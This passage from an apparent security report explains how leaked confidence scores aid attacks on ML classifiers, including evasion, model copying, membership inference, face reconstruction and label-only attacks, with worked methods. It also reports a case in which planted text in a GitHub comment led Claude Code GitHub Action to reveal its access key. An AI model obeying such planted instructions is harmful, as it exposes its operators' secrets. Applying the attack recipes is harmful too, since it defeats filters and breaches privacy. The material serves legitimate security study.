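Customers could easily stop the leak. Proofpoint recommended setting the filter to reject mail for nonexistent recipients, so that the mail server would have nothing to bounce. Customers could also turn off the header. Proofpoint said that they mainly used it to see scores in other systems, and that removing it would not make the filter less effective. Most customers would therefore have lost little by withholding scores, and the researchers would not have had the data they needed for their surrogate.

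### Credentials in the logs of AI tools

Logs from AI tools can also contain access keys. In June 2026, Microsoft security researchers described a weakness in Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's tool for running its Claude model on software projects hosted on GitHub. According to MITRE, the researchers put instructions, worded as a compliance review, into text that outsiders can add to a project, such as a comment. Claude followed the instructions and revealed the secret key that the tool used to access Anthropic's service. Microsoft said the key might also leak in several other places, including the project's workflow logs, depending on the settings.

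This was a laboratory demonstration, and it exposed an access key but no model scores. Anthropic fixed the weakness on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it. A stolen key could still help with a score-based attack, because the attacker could send queries through someone else's account at their expense. But keys are probably a more attractive target than scores, because a thief can use a key immediately and without knowing machine learning.

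### Do criminals use leaked scores?

Researchers carried out both 2019 attacks, so the cases show that leaked scores can be useful but not that criminals use them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly rely on simple tactics. Much of their evidence comes from the 100 adversarial web pages that NIST cites, which they found among a commercial phishing detector's uncertain cases.

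The pages date from July 2022. That month, the detector marked as uncertain 9,174 pages aimed at the 40 most frequently imitated websites. The phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to defeat software that reads text in images, and the tricks don't require confidence scores. The researchers admit they can't be certain how any page was made without asking its maker.

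The sample may also leave out the most relevant attacks. It contains only pages with uncertain scores, whereas an attacker who could see the scores would probably keep editing a page until the detector rated it harmless with high confidence, and no analyst would then review it. Phishers also had no direct access to this detector's scores. They could learn its verdict only by subscribing to the security product and waiting to see whether the page appeared on a blocklist. The study is good evidence about attackers without scores, but it can't show what they would do if scores leaked.

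Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which the attackers did have scores. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each of seven detectors gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but needed all 42 days of the contest and extensive expertise in web-page code. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

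The researchers conclude that query counts can leave out most of the work in an attack. But the contest rewarded teams for using few queries, so the winners had a reason to spend weeks avoiding them. A criminal who can send thousands of queries unnoticed may prefer to automate the search, as the fourth-placed team apparently did.

Large systems are also harder to search than a single model. The same paper describes Facebook's spam defences, which check a post's content and also look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts and unusual behaviour. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check failed, and the same post may get different responses at different times. If only the content check's score leaked, the spammer would still have to get past the other checks.

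Criminals have defeated commercial AI systems by simpler means. MITRE lists a fraud in which two people turned stolen photographs into videos, used them to deceive a Shanghai tax office's face-recognition system, and collected $77 million. In California, a man received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits after passing an automated identity check with fake driving licences and photographs of himself in wigs.

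### When changes around the model are enough

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that if attacks exploiting a model's weaknesses are rare, a company may do better to change the system around the model than to make the model resistant. A robust model, one built to resist adversarial inputs, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

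They compare the two kinds of model with a simple formula. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy $A$ and that a fraction $p$ of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. A robust model loses $z$ in accuracy but gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If every mistake costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models do equally well when

$$z = A\,p$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

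The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If a successful attack costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point becomes

$$z = \frac{r\,A\,p}{1 - p + r\,p}$$

When $r$ is 100, the robust model in the example can lose almost 48 percentage points and still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues accept that a large difference in costs can justify a robust model. For an antivirus product, where one missed file may compromise a whole network, the difference could easily be that large.

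Other suggested defenses include requiring a credit card or other proof of identity before anyone can send queries, adding hand-written rules, checking a random sample of the model's decisions, and retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. These measures suit a hosted service better than software that customers install, because an attacker running the model on their own machine can avoid the provider's limits on queries.

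The paper reaches different conclusions about the two 2019 cases, largely for this reason. It says Proofpoint needed no particular remedy because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of its detection system. That claim is based on Proofpoint's own reply, so it isn't independent support for the company's position. For Cylance, the paper calls robust machine learning "one of the only viable options", because antivirus companies sell to home users and anyone can buy the product and take it apart. It also notes that people fighting spam had known about the basic trick since at least 2005, when researchers showed that adding "good words" to spam could get it past a filter.

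### What evidence of criminal use would look like

Public incident records are a poor guide to how often criminals use leaked scores. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the more than 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database in August 2022, "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. But a victim may never discover this kind of attack. Skylight Cyber's researchers ran their scoring program on their own computer, and a criminal who did the same would leave no queries for Cylance to find.

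The most direct evidence that criminals use logs and leaked scores would be their own tools. Police or security firms might seize a program that runs a score-based search using a product's logs or message headers. A surrogate model trained on a product's leaked scores would be equally strong evidence, as would an offer to sell such a model on a criminal forum.

Mail records could also provide evidence, because an attacker who copied the Proofpoint method would send many differently worded emails to nonexistent addresses at organisations that use the same filter. Spammers who guess names also write to nonexistent addresses, so bounced mail alone would prove little. The evidence would be much stronger if the same sender later launched a campaign full of words associated with favourable leaked scores.

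Malware with irrelevant text appended would be weak evidence that criminals had used leaked scores, because they could have copied the idea from Skylight Cyber's publication without seeing any scores. Investigators would need to find text fitted to a different product or a later version of the model, and then rule out that the attacker had extracted the model from the software.

Providers could test whether criminals use the scores by removing them from the headers or logs of some customers, chosen at random. If criminals use the scores, and need each customer's own, fewer malicious messages should reach the customers whose scores were removed. But a surrogate model trained on one customer's scores might work against all customers, in which case the comparison would show no difference even though the leak was doing harm.

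## What else can be worked out from confidence scores?

Confidence scores can help an attacker copy a model, as in the Proofpoint case. The attacker can then use the copy to find adversarial inputs for a transfer attack on the original. The scores can also reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, and which features the model associates with a class.

### Calculating the parameters of a simple model

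If a model is simple enough, an attacker can copy it exactly from its confidence scores. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) by treating each score as an equation whose unknowns are the model's parameters, the numbers learned during training.

The spam filter with two features is a logistic regression, a common type of model that adds up weighted features and passes the sum through the sigmoid. Suppose the spammer knows this but doesn't know the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ or the constant $b$. The log-odds of a score, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal the sum before the sigmoid. For the first three queries they were 1.5, 1.7 and 1.4, which gives three equations:

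$$\begin{aligned} 1.0\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 + b &= 1.5 \\ 1.1\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 + b &= 1.7 \\ 1.0\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2 + b &= 1.4 \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.1\,w_1 = 0.2$, so $w_1 = 2$. Subtracting the first from the third gives $0.1\,w_2 = -0.1$, so $w_2 = -1$. Substituting these values into the first equation gives $b = 0$.

The spammer now has a copy of the whole filter and can plan messages without sending any. The spammer can calculate from it that the smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers $x_1$ by 0.6 and raises $x_2$ by 0.3. The message that got through in the earlier search raised $x_2$ by twice as much.

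A logistic regression with $d$ features has $d+1$ parameters, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to recover them, however much data the owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. With more than two classes, each response supplies one equation per class, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to solve them numerically. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries still produced a copy that gave the same label as the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

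Decision trees need a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the customer is over 40, and every input that ends at the same leaf gets the same label and score. The attacker can therefore recognise a leaf by its score. By changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to jump, the attacker finds where each test divides the inputs. BigML, a company that hosted such models, also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the score from the point where the tree could go no further. This let the researchers work down from the top of the tree, which cut the number of queries for one tree with 318 leaves from 101,057 to 29,609.

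The researchers tested both methods on commercial services, using models from their own accounts as the targets. Every copy in the table matched its target on all the inputs they tested.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | logistic regression | handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | logistic regression | census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
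| BigML | decision tree | credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | decision tree | survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon copies cost 7 and 15 cents. The census figure includes queries the researchers used to work out how Amazon sorted numerical features into ranges before passing them to the model.

### Training an imitation of a large model

Equation solving becomes impractical as models grow. Tramèr and colleagues also copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, but they needed 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, for the copy to agree with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. At the same rate, a network with 25 million parameters would take 125 million queries. The equations for a neural network are also harder to solve, because a numerical search can get stuck on a solution that fits only roughly.

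Attackers build a surrogate, a network that behaves like the large target network without sharing its parameters. They send the target many inputs, record the responses, and train the surrogate to reproduce them. Confidence scores help because they carry more information than a label. For example, scores of 0.66 for spam and 0.24 for ordinary mail show that the classification was fairly close, which the label "spam" alone would not.

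The attacker also needs suitable inputs. Some attacks described in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) use data similar to the target's training data, and these give the most faithful copies. Others generate synthetic inputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) identifies compromised logs as another possible source. An attacker who obtains a log containing both inputs and scores can train a surrogate on it without sending any queries.

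A copy can be judged by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, or by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target, including when the target is wrong. Someone who wants to avoid paying for the service needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more for a transfer attack, especially near the boundaries between classes, where adversarial inputs usually lie.

In an experiment in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an attacker tried to copy a model using unsuitable data. The target classified microscope images of tissue from the PathMNIST collection, but the attacker queried it with everyday photographs and a different set of tissue images. The copies reached 37.06% accuracy when the target returned scores and 40.15% when it returned only labels, so neither would be much use as a replacement for the service. The better result with labels is surprising, but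 one comparison with such poorly matched data is weak evidence that scores don't help.

How well adversarial inputs transfer depends on how closely the copy matches the original. Every message that fools an exact copy of the spam filter also fools the original, but imitations are less reliable. Inputs made on the weak surrogate in the ZOO experiments rarely worked on the target, though that task was harder because it required a particular wrong answer. In the Kaspersky case, most of the malware worked. An attacker with a mediocre surrogate can make several candidates and test each one on the target with a single query.

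Some recent work assumes an attacker who never queries the target. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker trains a surrogate on public data and uses it to attack systems that classify network traffic. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies image attacks under the same restriction and argues that robust models make better surrogates for attacking other models. Withholding scores can't stop these attacks, but it should matter more when no public data resembles the target's training data, because the attacker then has to learn from the target's responses. Researchers are also extending model copying to language models that return only text, as in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026).

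### Was this record in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a particular record and tries to work out whether it was part of a model's training data. Membership can itself be a secret. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the training data has that disease.

The attack works because training raises the score of the correct class on each training record. A model that has partly memorised its data might give the correct class 0.99 on a training record and 0.80 on a similar new one. In the simplest version, the attacker picks a threshold and guesses that any record scoring above it was in the training data.

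In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) found a way to learn from examples how a model's confidence scores differ between records it was trained on and other records. The attacker can't see which records the target model was trained on, but can train similar models, called shadow models, on known data.

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different samples of them, preferably with the same commercial service that trained the target.
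2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of new ones, and marks the resulting lists of scores "in" or "out".
3. From these marked lists, the attacker trains another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out".
4. The attacker sends the record in question to the target and gives the returned scores to the attack model, which guesses whether the record was in the training data.

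An attacker who has no suitable records can use the target's scores to generate them. Shokri and colleagues started with random shopping records and kept changes that raised the score of a chosen class, much as an attacker does when searching for an adversarial input. Each finished record took 156 queries on average, so generating all 30,000 would have taken about 4.7 million queries.

The researchers tested the attack on models trained by Google's service. In the table, precision is the share of records the attack labeled as members that were members. The test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would score 50%.

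| Training data | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping records | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping records | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping records | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

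The attack did best when the model was much more accurate on its training records than on new ones, a problem known as overfitting. Having more classes also helped, because the attacker received more scores. But overfitting doesn't fully explain how well the attack worked. Amazon's default model for the 100-class shopping data was 46.8% accurate on new records, lower than Google's, yet the attack's median precision against it was only 74%.

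The 93.5% precision also depends on the equal split between members and non-members. The attack identified 99.4% of members, so that precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. Only 10,000 of the 197,324 shopping records were in the training data. If an attacker tested every record with the same error rates, the attack would correctly flag about 9,900 members and wrongly flag about 12,900 non-members, and precision would fall to 43%.

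Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average accuracy is the wrong measure, partly for this reason. They compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

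A real attack that uses a simple threshold had a similar problem. It was about 60% accurate on a model trained on CIFAR-10, but among the 1% of pictures it ranked as most likely to be members of the training set, it was right only 48% of the time. Most of its accuracy came from identifying non-members, because a picture on which the model did badly was almost certainly not in the training set.

Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as 0.1%. To do well on this measure, an attack has to account for how hard each record is to classify. A model might give a typical picture of a ship a score of 0.99 whether or not it trained on that picture, but give an unusual one 0.99 only if it did. The same score is therefore strong evidence of membership for the unusual picture and almost none for the typical one.

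Their own method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, makes this comparison with shadow models. Half of the shadow models include the record in their training data and half leave it out. The attacker converts each model's score for the correct class to log-odds, the same conversion that exposed the spam filter's parameters, and calculates the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each half. If the target's score has log-odds $\phi$, the evidence for membership is

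$$\Lambda = \frac{N(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{N(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

where $N$ is the height of the normal, or bell-shaped, curve at $\phi$. A high ratio means that the score looks much more like those from models that trained on the record. The conversion to log-odds matters because the raw scores don't follow a bell-shaped curve.

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes.

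| Attack | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

"Members found" is the share of members each attack identified while mislabelling 0.1% of non-members as members. On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA's 8.4% means about 2,100 members correctly identified and 25 non-members mislabelled. Average accuracy hides most of the improvement, because LiRA's is only about four percentage points higher than the older attack's.

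LiRA is also worrying because it worked on a model that wasn't badly overfitted. The CIFAR-10 model in these tests classified about 92% of new pictures correctly, compared with 60% for the one that Shokri and colleagues attacked. But the attacker needs the record, its correct label and plenty of similar data, and has to train up to 256 shadow models. Training all 256 for CIFAR takes a little over a day at the reported six minutes each, but attacking a large commercial model would take far more computing.

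Other researchers have made the attack simpler. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model, and *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that simple thresholds come close to the accuracy of the original shadow-model attack. Those comparisons used average accuracy, so they don't show that the simpler attacks can identify anyone reliably. By 2026 the stricter measure had become common. *LeakBoost* (2026), which proposes a new attack, calls it the convention and reports average performance only as a supplement. Attacks can also use information other than scores, such as the explanations used in *XposedMIA*.

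### Reconstructing a face from a name

In model inversion, the attacker starts without a record, picks a class and searches for an input that the model scores highly for that class. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used this method to recover faces from face-recognition models, in which each class is one person.

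Their attack begins with a blank image and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the score for the chosen name:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \lambda \nabla f_{\text{name}}(x_i)$$

Here $f_{\text{name}}$ is the score for that person, $\nabla f_{\text{name}}$ is its gradient and $\lambda$ is the step size, which the researchers set to 0.1. The search is like the search for an adversarial input, except that the image doesn't have to stay close to a starting photograph.

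The researchers trained three models on photographs of 40 people and reconstructed a face for each name. They showed each reconstruction to paid workers, who matched it to one of five photographs or said that the person wasn't there. For the simplest model, the workers were right about 75% of the time, and the most skilled workers about 95%. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The two more complex models produced blurrier faces, which workers identified less accurately, though still well above chance.

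Those reconstructions used gradients from inside the model. An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate each gradient with about 20,600 queries, two for each of the 10,304 pixels. This worked well on the simplest model, but at 70 milliseconds per query, reconstructing one face from either of the other two models would have taken 50 to 80 days. More efficient ways of estimating gradients, such as NES, would probably shorten that considerably.

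Attackers can also use fewer queries by copying the model first. Tramèr and colleagues copied the simplest face model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces using the copy. The results looked the same as those from the original model. Reconstructing the faces directly through the service would have taken about 800,000 queries.

### What a reconstruction reveals about training records

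Shokri and colleagues point out that model inversion produces something closer to an average of a class than to a training photograph, even when the result is a recognisable face. In the face model, every photograph in a class shows the same person, so the average looks like that person. When they inverted a CIFAR-10 model, whose classes contain many different aeroplanes or cats, the images were unrecognisable. The truck came closest, but it only vaguely resembled an average truck.

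An average face can still seriously harm someone's privacy, because it may let a stranger who knows their name recognise them. But it doesn't prove that any particular photograph was in the training data.

An attacker can also try to infer a missing fact about someone. Fredrikson and others guessed patients' genetic markers using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The guesses were only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of the information came from a real link between genes and dose, which the model would have learned without any one patient's data.

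Confidence scores can help an attacker guess a sensitive attribute. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attacker who knows everything in a record, including the outcome the model should predict, except one yes-or-no answer. The attacker queries the model with each possible answer. If both predictions are right, the attacker picks the answer that gave the higher score. If both are wrong, the attacker picks the one that gave the lower score, because a lower score means less confidence in the wrong prediction.

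This kind of guess does sometimes depend on the training records. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked two BigML decision trees built from surveys with questions about infidelity and pornography. Their attack inferred the answers of people in the training data with no false positives, but was much less precise for other people. It relied on the number of training records for each path through the tree, which BigML gave to anyone who could download the model.

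A few models contain training records. Kernel logistic regression, which no major service offered in 2016, uses some of its training examples as parameters, so copying the model also copies those examples. Tramèr and colleagues recovered images of handwritten digits that closely resembled the originals. Shokri and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because all handwritten 1s look much alike.

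Later attacks on deep networks produce more convincing faces. In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Zhang, Jia and colleagues trained an image generator on public photographs and searched its outputs, so the search covered only images that look like faces. They report that this improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. But the generator may have learned a realistic nose or hairline from the public photographs, so such detail isn't evidence of a leak.

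Work from 2025 casts doubt on many reported successes. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second model, trained on the same private data, classifies it as the intended person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reassessed 27 versions of the attack and found that this test consistently passed many images that didn't look like the person. These images behave like adversarial inputs that fool both the target and the second model. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a related problem, in which images that resemble random noise still receive high confidence from the evaluation model. Published success rates therefore overstate how much private information inversion recovers, and tests in which people compare the faces, like the one in 2015, are more trustworthy.

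### Recovering an input from its scores

Logs may hold the scores for customers' inputs, which creates a further risk because an attacker who obtains the scores may be able to approximate the inputs. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, trained a second network that takes a list of the target model's scores and produces an approximation of the input. An attacker can train such a network by sending images to the service and recording the scores.

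This attack tries to reconstruct a particular input instead of a class average, and the input doesn't have to come from the training data. An operator who deletes customers' photographs but keeps their full lists of scores may therefore still be storing a rough version of the photographs. Keeping only the highest scores removes some of that information. But according to *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), attackers can shorten the lists of scores for public images in the same way before training the reverse network, so that it learns to work from shortened lists.

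## How much does hiding the scores help, and what do users lose?

Hiding confidence scores makes most attacks slower and more expensive, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can send enough queries. A provider can round the scores, return only the highest few, or return the label alone. None of these changes the model, so an input that fooled it before will still fool it. Hiding the scores also makes the service less useful to the many customers who use them to decide how far to trust an answer.

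### Rounding the scores

With exact scores, the spammer needed three queries to work out the two-feature filter's weights of 2 and −1. Suppose the filter rounds its scores to two decimals. It then returns 0.82, 0.85 and 0.80 for the same three messages, and the log-odds are 1.5163, 1.7346 and 1.3863. The first two differ by 0.2183. Dividing this difference by the step of 0.1 gives a weight of about 2.18 for $x_1$, and the same calculation with the first and third gives about −1.30 for $x_2$.

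The spammer can remove most of this error by changing each feature by a larger step between queries. Rounding changes each log-odds value here by at most about 0.04. The spammer divides by the step size to calculate a weight, so the same rounding error affects the weight only a tenth as much with a step of 1 as with a step of 0.1. The table shows the weights the spammer would calculate with each step size, starting from the original message each time.

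| Scores returned | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.00 and −1.00 | 2.00 and −1.00 |
| Two decimals | 2.18 and −1.30 | 2.01 and −1.03 |
| One decimal | 0 and 0 | 1.79 and −0.98 |

Rounding scores to one decimal stops the spammer from searching in small steps, because all three messages then score 0.8, but it doesn't stop a search in large steps or a random search. When the spammer searched in steps of 0.6, the exact scores were 0.818, 0.937, 0.574 and 0.426. Rounded to 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, they lead to the same choices and the same successful message.

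An attacker can recover exact scores from rounded ones by making extra queries. As the spammer gradually lowers $x_1$, the returned score switches from 0.82 to 0.81 where the exact score is 0.815, so finding the switch reveals the exact score at that point.

Rounding hinders an attacker more when the model is very confident. In the earlier example of the bagel photograph, the score for "grand piano" was 0.0006%, or 0.000006 as a probability. Rounded to two decimals, that probability is 0.00 until the exact score has grown more than 800-fold. Until then, the rounded score gives no guidance to an attacker who wants the piano label, and taking logarithms doesn't help because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

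### Returning only the top few scores

Returning only the top score hides more when the model has more classes. It hides nothing in a two-class spam filter, because the two scores sum to 1 and an attacker can calculate the second from the first. In a model with 1,000 classes, it hides the other 999 scores.

An attacker can get around the missing scores by starting from an image of the target class, as in the attack on Google's service. When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top label and its score, this method took about four times as many queries as an attack with all the scores. Hiding the other scores therefore gives the provider a modest benefit, and few customers would miss them.

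### How an attack works with labels alone

For a two-class filter, a label is a score rounded to the nearest whole number. An attacker can use it like any other rounded score, by finding the point where it switches. This point lies on the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates inputs with different labels.

The spammer starts with the original message, where $x_1$ is 1.0 and $x_2$ is 0.5, and looks for the boundary by lowering $x_1$. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining range.

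| Query | $x_1$ lowered by | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | ordinary | 0 and 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | spam | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | ordinary | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | spam | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6875 | spam | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

By the tenth query the range is only 0.002 wide, and the spammer knows that the boundary is 0.75 away. The same procedure for $x_2$ shows that raising it by 1.5 reaches the boundary. The distance for $x_1$ is half the distance for $x_2$, so $x_1$ must have twice the weight. The spammer can also infer the signs of the weights, because the boundary was reached by lowering $x_1$ and by raising $x_2$.

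The spammer now knows the relative weights, after using about ten queries per direction instead of one. The size of the weights remains unknown, because a filter with weights of 20 and −10 would give every message the same label as this one does. But the ratio is enough to evade the filter. The shortest way to the boundary is to lower $x_1$ by two units for every unit $x_2$ is raised. One more search along that line finds the same smallest change that the copied filter gave, which is to lower $x_1$ by 0.6 and raise $x_2$ by 0.3.

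The boundary of a neural network is curved, so one set of measurements isn't enough, and testing every pixel separately would take far too long. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* divides the usual attack into finding a starting direction and then refining it. In more detail, a typical attack goes like this:

1. The attacker finds any input that gets a wrong label, such as random noise or a different picture.
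2. By repeated halving, the attacker moves along the line between this input and the original until the two sides of the boundary are very close together.
3. The attacker sends small random variations of the point on the boundary and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.
4. The attacker moves along the boundary to a point closer to the original, and repeats the last two steps until the change is small enough or the queries run out.

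A score-based attack starts at the original image and moves away from it until the label changes, whereas a label-only attack starts with a change that already alters the label and then makes that change smaller.

The third step resembles NES, the method that estimates a slope from random patterns. If the attacker adds $m$ small random patterns $u_i$ to the boundary point, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\, u_i$$

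where $s_i$ is 1 if the model gets that variation wrong and −1 if it gets it right. NES weights each pattern by how much the score moved, but labels show only which side of the boundary the variation fell on. The method also works only near the boundary. Further away, every variation gets the same label, so the attacker can't tell a good pattern from a bad one.

### From a million queries to a few thousand

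*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first well-known attack that works without scores. It starts with an image the model already misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary, keeping those that bring the image closer to the original. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images, all to make the change smaller. The final changes were about as small as those from attacks that can read the model's gradients, so hiding the scores slowed the attack but had little effect on the quality of the result.

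HopSkipJump replaced the random steps with moves whose direction comes from the estimate in the formula above. Another attack, Sign-OPT, measures the distance to the boundary in one direction, then checks whether it would be shorter in a slightly different one. This check takes a single query, in which the attacker goes the same distance in the new direction and sees whether the label is already wrong. Sign-OPT typically tries 200 such directions before each move.

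RayS avoids estimating slopes. When the limit is on the largest change to any single value, the attacker may as well change every value by the full amount, and only has to decide which to raise and which to lower. RayS starts by raising every value. It then reverses half of them, keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer, and goes on to quarters, eighths and smaller groups. The spam filter has two features, so there are only four directions. Raising both features never reaches the boundary, but lowering $x_1$ while raising $x_2$ reaches it when each has moved by 0.5.

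*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work on label-only attacks to consider budgets below 1,000 queries. Several recent methods aim for similar budgets. ADBA, a successor to RayS, skips many of the exact distance measurements by comparing two reversals at a time. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* calculates the first direction from the pattern of coarse and fine detail in the image, which takes no queries. It reports that Blacklight, a defence that stores earlier queries and looks for suspicious ones, detected none of its attacks. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports using queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods.

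In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced much of the difficulty of getting a chosen wrong label to the start of the attack, when the attacker must find a direction for changing the image that leads to that label. They took 5,000 images from each of three collections and set a direction for each image by comparing it with a second one. They raised each pixel value that was higher in the second image and usually lowered the rest. They then checked whether moving in that direction, by any of 200 distances, produced the chosen label.

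| Collection | Second image from another class | Second image from the wanted class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

On ImageNet, an attacker would therefore need to try about ten images of the wanted class on average to find a direction that works, compared with nearly 200 images of other classes. GuidedRay makes varied copies of images from the wanted class, screens each direction with one query, and applies the search from RayS. Yuan and colleagues compared it with five other label-only attacks, allowing 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and it had the highest success rate at every level. After reaching the wanted class, an attack must still shrink the change to within the limit, but even 5,000 queries would have been far too few for the Boundary Attack.

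### How many more queries do labels cost?

The 2018 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues allows a direct comparison because the model, the limit on the change and the goal stayed the same. The table adds the time and cost to the query counts given earlier. The cost is based on the price they quote from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, which is $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

| Service returns | Success rate | Median queries | Time at one query a minute | Cost |
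|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | 8 days | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 34 days | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 5 years | $6,480 |

By this measure, an attacker who sees only labels needs about 230 times as many queries as one who sees scores. The figure for labels comes from 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others, but the difference is far too large for the smaller sample to matter.

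The method for labels was inefficient, however. The attacker estimated the missing score by adding random noise to many copies of the image and counting how many received the wanted label. A large share meant the image was well inside the wanted class. With 50 noisy copies per estimate, an attack that needed 10,000 scores needs 500,000 labels. Newer attacks use labels much more efficiently, so 230 is probably far too high for an attacker today.

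How much hiding scores helps also depends on the attack method. Suya and colleagues compared attacks on a service that returned the top label and its score, with up to 100,000 queries to get a chosen wrong class. SignFlip, which uses only the label, did best at most query budgets, ahead of their top-few attack. Hiding the score would therefore have gained the provider little against an attacker who had picked the best available method.

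A full list of scores is more useful to an attacker. Square Attack used one to fool an undefended model in an average of 134 queries, with any wrong class counting as success. GuidedRay's query budgets are larger, but its task is also harder, so the ratio between the two numbers would be misleading.

Some of the attacker's advantage doesn't depend on what the service returns. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compared 29 score-based and label-only attacks on the same set of models. It found that label-only attacks had improved steadily from 2017 to 2022, and that the strongest of them, CISA, was guided by a surrogate model, as were the strongest score-based attacks. An attacker with a good surrogate may also skip the search and try a transfer attack, which needs no scores from the target.

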